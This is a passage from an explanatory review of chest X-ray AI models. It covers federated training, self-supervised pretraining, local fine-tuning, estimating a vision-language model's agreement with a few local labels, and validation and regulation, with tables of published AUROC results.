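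Hospitals that can't share images can use federated training. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the weight changes to a central server, which combines them and returns the updated model for another round. Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues tested this on five datasets and seven shared labels. They left out one dataset at a time and trained on 15,000 images from each of the other four. For comparison, they trained models on 60,000 images from a single source. The table gives the average AUROC on the omitted dataset.

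| Tested on | Best single source | Weakest single source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.869 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.846 (ChestX-ray14) | 0.870 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.740 (CheXpert) | 0.707 (PadChest) | 0.739 |
| CheXpert | 0.765 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.730 (PadChest) | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.769 (CheXpert) | 0.745 (PadChest) | 0.766 |
| PadChest | 0.824 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.804 (ChestX-ray14) | 0.828 |

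The comparison omits models trained only on VinDr-CXR because it has too few images. With the amount of data held equal, the four-source model roughly matched the best single-source model on four datasets and did worse on CheXpert, although the researchers conclude that diverse data is critical for transfer. The four-source model's practical advantage is that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which source will suit the new hospital.

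MIMIC-CXR was the best training source for models tested on CheXpert, which has the same label list and labelling software. This suggests that matching labels can help more than variety. Similarities between the patients may also explain the result, since most frontal images in both datasets are AP views.

When the researchers used all the available images, federated training beat training on any single source on every dataset left out, but it also used far more data. For the test on VinDr-CXR, for example, the four sources supplied 473,513 images, while the largest single source had 170,153. Like Cohen and colleagues' pooled model, the federated model had both more images and more labels, so the result can't show which kind of shift the remedy addressed.

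Federated training also benefits small hospitals more than large ones. When all five sites took part, the AUROC on VinDr-CXR's own test images rose from 0.887 to 0.944, but it stayed the same at Stanford and in Boston, which had the most data. Federated training also may not help a clinic detect an unusual disease such as tuberculosis, because training on the seven shared labels discards those cases.

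### Pretraining without labels

In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in hidden parts, so radiologists' choice of words doesn't affect this stage. A clinic can then freeze the network and train only a small classifier on its own labels. If the network's feature vector has 1,024 numbers, the simplest classifier has 1,025 values to set for each finding, so training it takes much less labelled data than training a whole network.

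*Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* argues for using self-supervised networks where labelled data is scarce. These networks can also help with tasks outside the usual label lists. For example, *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) reports better detection of misplaced tubes.

Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues tested whether this kind of pretraining helps models transfer. They compared DINOv3, which learned from unlabelled photographs, with a network pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Neither had seen a radiograph before. They trained the whole of each network on Boston images, then compared it at the NIH and Stanford with a model trained there. These are the AUROCs for the better of two network designs:

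| Pretraining | NIH: trained there | NIH: trained in Boston | Stanford: trained there | Stanford: trained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.825 | 0.798 |
| DINOv3 | 0.793 | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.807 |

Self-supervised pretraining slightly improved all the models, but barely changed how far the Boston models trailed local ones at Stanford. At the NIH, the gap shrank in this design and grew slightly in the other. Enlarging the images from 224 to 512 pixels a side, a simpler change, helped transfer about as much, raising the external AUROC by 0.008 to 0.015. In a separate dataset of children's radiographs, neither change made a significant difference.

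The same team then deliberately added errors to the VinDr-CXR training labels. At the highest setting, they changed 40% of positive labels to negative and 10% of negative labels to positive, but left the test labels unchanged. DINOv3's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.779, while the ImageNet network's fell less, from 0.864 to 0.807. Pretraining without labels therefore does not remove the need for good labels at the next stage.

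That test was harsher for rare findings than it looks from the percentages. Atelectasis appears on about 0.8% of VinDr-CXR images, or 80 in 10,000. The highest setting would remove 32 of those labels and add 992 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the positive labels would be correct. Even Stanford's report-derived labels are much more accurate than that.

Freezing the network also lowered accuracy. A very large frozen DINOv3 network with a small classifier reached an AUROC of 0.777 on ChestX-ray14, compared with 0.823 for the best smaller network trained in full. Networks pretrained on medical images may do better. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) reports pneumothorax AUROCs of 0.877 to 0.964 for frozen medical networks, with Ark+ the highest, and about 0.87 for two general-purpose networks. Each classifier was trained and tested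 on images from the same dataset, so these figures don't measure transfer.

Li and colleagues also found that the networks relied on chest drains. Drains were visible in 77% of the images with a small pneumothorax but only 11% of those without a pneumothorax. A small classifier on top of the frozen MedImageInsight network detected 97% of small pneumothoraces when a drain was visible. Without a drain, sensitivity fell to a level that the researchers compare to guessing, though judging that would also require the rate of false alarms. When they trained the whole networks on these labels, MedImageInsight detected 72% of the cases without a drain and Ark+ detected 59%. A small classifier can learn a misleading cue from local data even if the network beneath it was trained without labels.

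Some pretrained networks also learn from labels. The one that Glocker and colleagues audited was trained on disease labels taken from reports. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) found that MedImageInsight was slightly more accurate than CXR-Foundation on most tasks, and that CXR-Foundation's results were stable between the Boston and NIH data. Both datasets take their labels from reports, so this stability may not extend to tests against confirmed diagnoses.

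### The dispute over fine-tuning

Cohen and colleagues advise hospitals not to fine-tune a model on their own data, because it would adapt to local biases. The opposing argument is that a clinic needs a model whose alerts match what its own doctors mean by a finding and how they act on it. In Bajwa, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics*, fine-tuning seemed to work well. They trained a network on Stanford data, then continued training it on radiographs from Shifa International Hospital in Islamabad, which had supplied 80,035 images for the study. These are the AUROCs on held-out images from Shifa:

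| Label | Before local training | After local training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.852 | 0.880 | +0.028 |
| Atelectasis | 0.741 | 0.781 | +0.040 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.852 | 0.903 | +0.051 |
| Pneumonia | 0.716 | 0.797 | +0.081 |

The test labels came from a keyword search of Shifa's reports. The search counted "opacification" and "air space consolidation" as pneumonia, so Shifa's pneumonia label actually marked pale patches on the X-ray. Pneumonia also had the largest gain, as one would expect if the network had learned the local definition. The search also ignored negation and doubt. One sample report recommended a follow-up "to rule out cardiomegaly", and the search labelled it positive for cardiomegaly.

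On Stanford images that radiologists had labelled by eye, the network's average AUROC rose only from 0.824 to 0.834 after the local training, and on NIH images it fell from 0.821 to 0.806. Bajwa and colleagues may still have improved the detection of disease in Islamabad, where the patients and machines were also new to the network. Their test can't distinguish better detection from better agreement with the keyword search, because fine-tuning adapts a model to new images, labels and prevalence at once. If only the prevalence differs, a hospital can correct the scores without retraining the model.

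To settle the dispute for a particular finding, a hospital could score the model before and after fine-tuning against its own labels and against outcomes confirmed by CT, laboratory test or follow-up. It should set the thresholds so that both versions raise the same number of alerts. If the fine-tuned model agrees better with the labels and also finds more confirmed cases, the hospital should keep it. If only agreement with the labels improves, Cohen and colleagues' warning applies.

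Labels taken from radiologists' reports can miss tuberculosis. In the Yichang study, the reports missed most of the confirmed cases. A hospital with similar reports could train on laboratory results instead. If it has too few of these, it could have radiologists correct the report labels before training, as the Thai system's developers did.

For other findings, local practice is a reasonable standard. No laboratory test can determine how large an effusion must be before doctors want it reported, or whether they want alerts for pacemakers they already know about. A model that follows another hospital's rules on these points creates work without helping patients, so fine-tuning on local labels is sensible in these cases.

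Confirmed outcomes can mislead too, if the hospital looks for them only in patients its radiologists flagged. Suppose 100 patients have lung cancer, radiologists report something suspicious in 70, and only those 70 have a CT scan. A model that perfectly reproduces the radiologists' findings will detect all 70 confirmed cancers, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is really 70%. To detect this error, the hospital would have to scan or follow up a random sample of patients with unremarkable reports.

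### Checking a model with a few local labels

A hospital that does not modify the model still needs to know how far to trust it. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (August 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues tested three vision-language models on images from MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and OpenI, the Indiana collection. They asked about six findings in two ways, once with a single prompt requesting a written answer on all six and once with a separate yes-or-no question for each. They collected more than 345,000 answers.

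The models reported each of six findings as present or absent, without a confidence score, so the researchers tried to estimate how often each kind of answer would match a new hospital's labels. There are 12 kinds, because "effusion present" and "effusion absent" count separately. The researchers treated each hospital in turn as the new one and drew between 25 and 200 of its labels. Even 200 labels provide an average of only about 17 for each kind of answer.

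One method combines the local counts with a starting estimate based mostly on the other institutions. If $y$ of $n$ local verdicts match the labels, the estimated agreement is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{y + \alpha}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the starting estimate. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, it is 80% and counts as much as five local verdicts. If only three of eight local verdicts then match, the estimate falls to 7/13, or 54%. With more local labels, the starting estimate matters less.

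Yu and colleagues judged the methods by Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance of agreement and the result (1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch), so lower is better. The method above scored 0.0853 for the written answers of the two main models, and a regression that used only local labels scored 0.0855. A more elaborate procedure, which chose among seven methods by their performance at the other institutions, scored 0.1083. Using one overall agreement rate for every verdict scored 0.1177.

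The two simple methods performed too similarly to rank, because changing the version of the statistical software could alter results by more than the difference between them. Their advantage over methods that relied more heavily on the other institutions came mainly from MIMIC-CXR. The first method's 95% intervals were too narrow, containing the true count only 87% of the time overall and 78% at MIMIC-CXR.

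Results from the other two sites would have suggested 97% agreement for MedGemma at MIMIC-CXR, but the actual figure was 60%, the largest drop of any model. Labelling rules could account for much of that drop. The researchers excluded blank and uncertain entries in the MIMIC-CXR labels, which removed 14,635 of MedGemma's 18,547 answers. If they had counted those entries as negative and MedGemma had called every one absent, its agreement would have been about 92%. A hospital that ran this check could therefore get a very different result depending on how it treated findings that its reports didn't mention or left uncertain.

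A model can agree with most labels without being useful. MedGemma's written answers on PadChest never listed a finding as present. Each finding was positive in fewer than 10% of the images there, so a model that always answers "absent" agrees with more than 90% of the labels while detecting nothing. LLaVA-Med's written answers never listed a finding at any site, yet it answered yes to every yes-or-no question. Because answers can depend on how the question is asked, a clinic would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the wording of its prompts.

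The labels were also an unreliable guide to what the images showed. A doctoral researcher in medical imaging on the team read 150 studies without seeing the models' answers, and the agreement between these readings and the datasets' labels had a kappa of only 0.50. Yu and colleagues stress that the method estimates a model's agreement with local labels, not whether the model is right about the patient.

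### Repeated checks and regulation

Youssef and colleagues argued in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace external validation of medical AI. Much of the evidence from working clinics supports repeated checks, because the software and the patients change over time. An external test at one hospital can't predict such changes at another.

The difficulty is finding enough confirmed cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a clinic needs roughly 138 patients who have the disease:

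$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

At a prevalence of 1%, that means confirming the diagnosis in about 13,800 patients. Few rural clinics could do this once, let alone after every update. Several clinics with similar patients and the same software could combine their cases, and a national tuberculosis programme could organise this. Buyers would still need external tests to decide which product to try first.

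A manufacturer that changes its model may also have to satisfy a regulator. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues note that US Food and Drug Administration guidance lets a manufacturer specify in advance a planned replacement of the underlying model and the protocol for validating it. If the protocol uses only report-derived labels, a new version could pass just by matching the reports more closely.

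Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that is sufficiently representative and takes account of the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system. It also covers how developers label the data and what they assume it measures, so the developers of a chest X-ray model should have to explain whether "pneumonia" means a confirmed infection, a pale patch on the image or a word in a report. A clinic choosing a product can ask the same question and request the full list of labels with their definitions.
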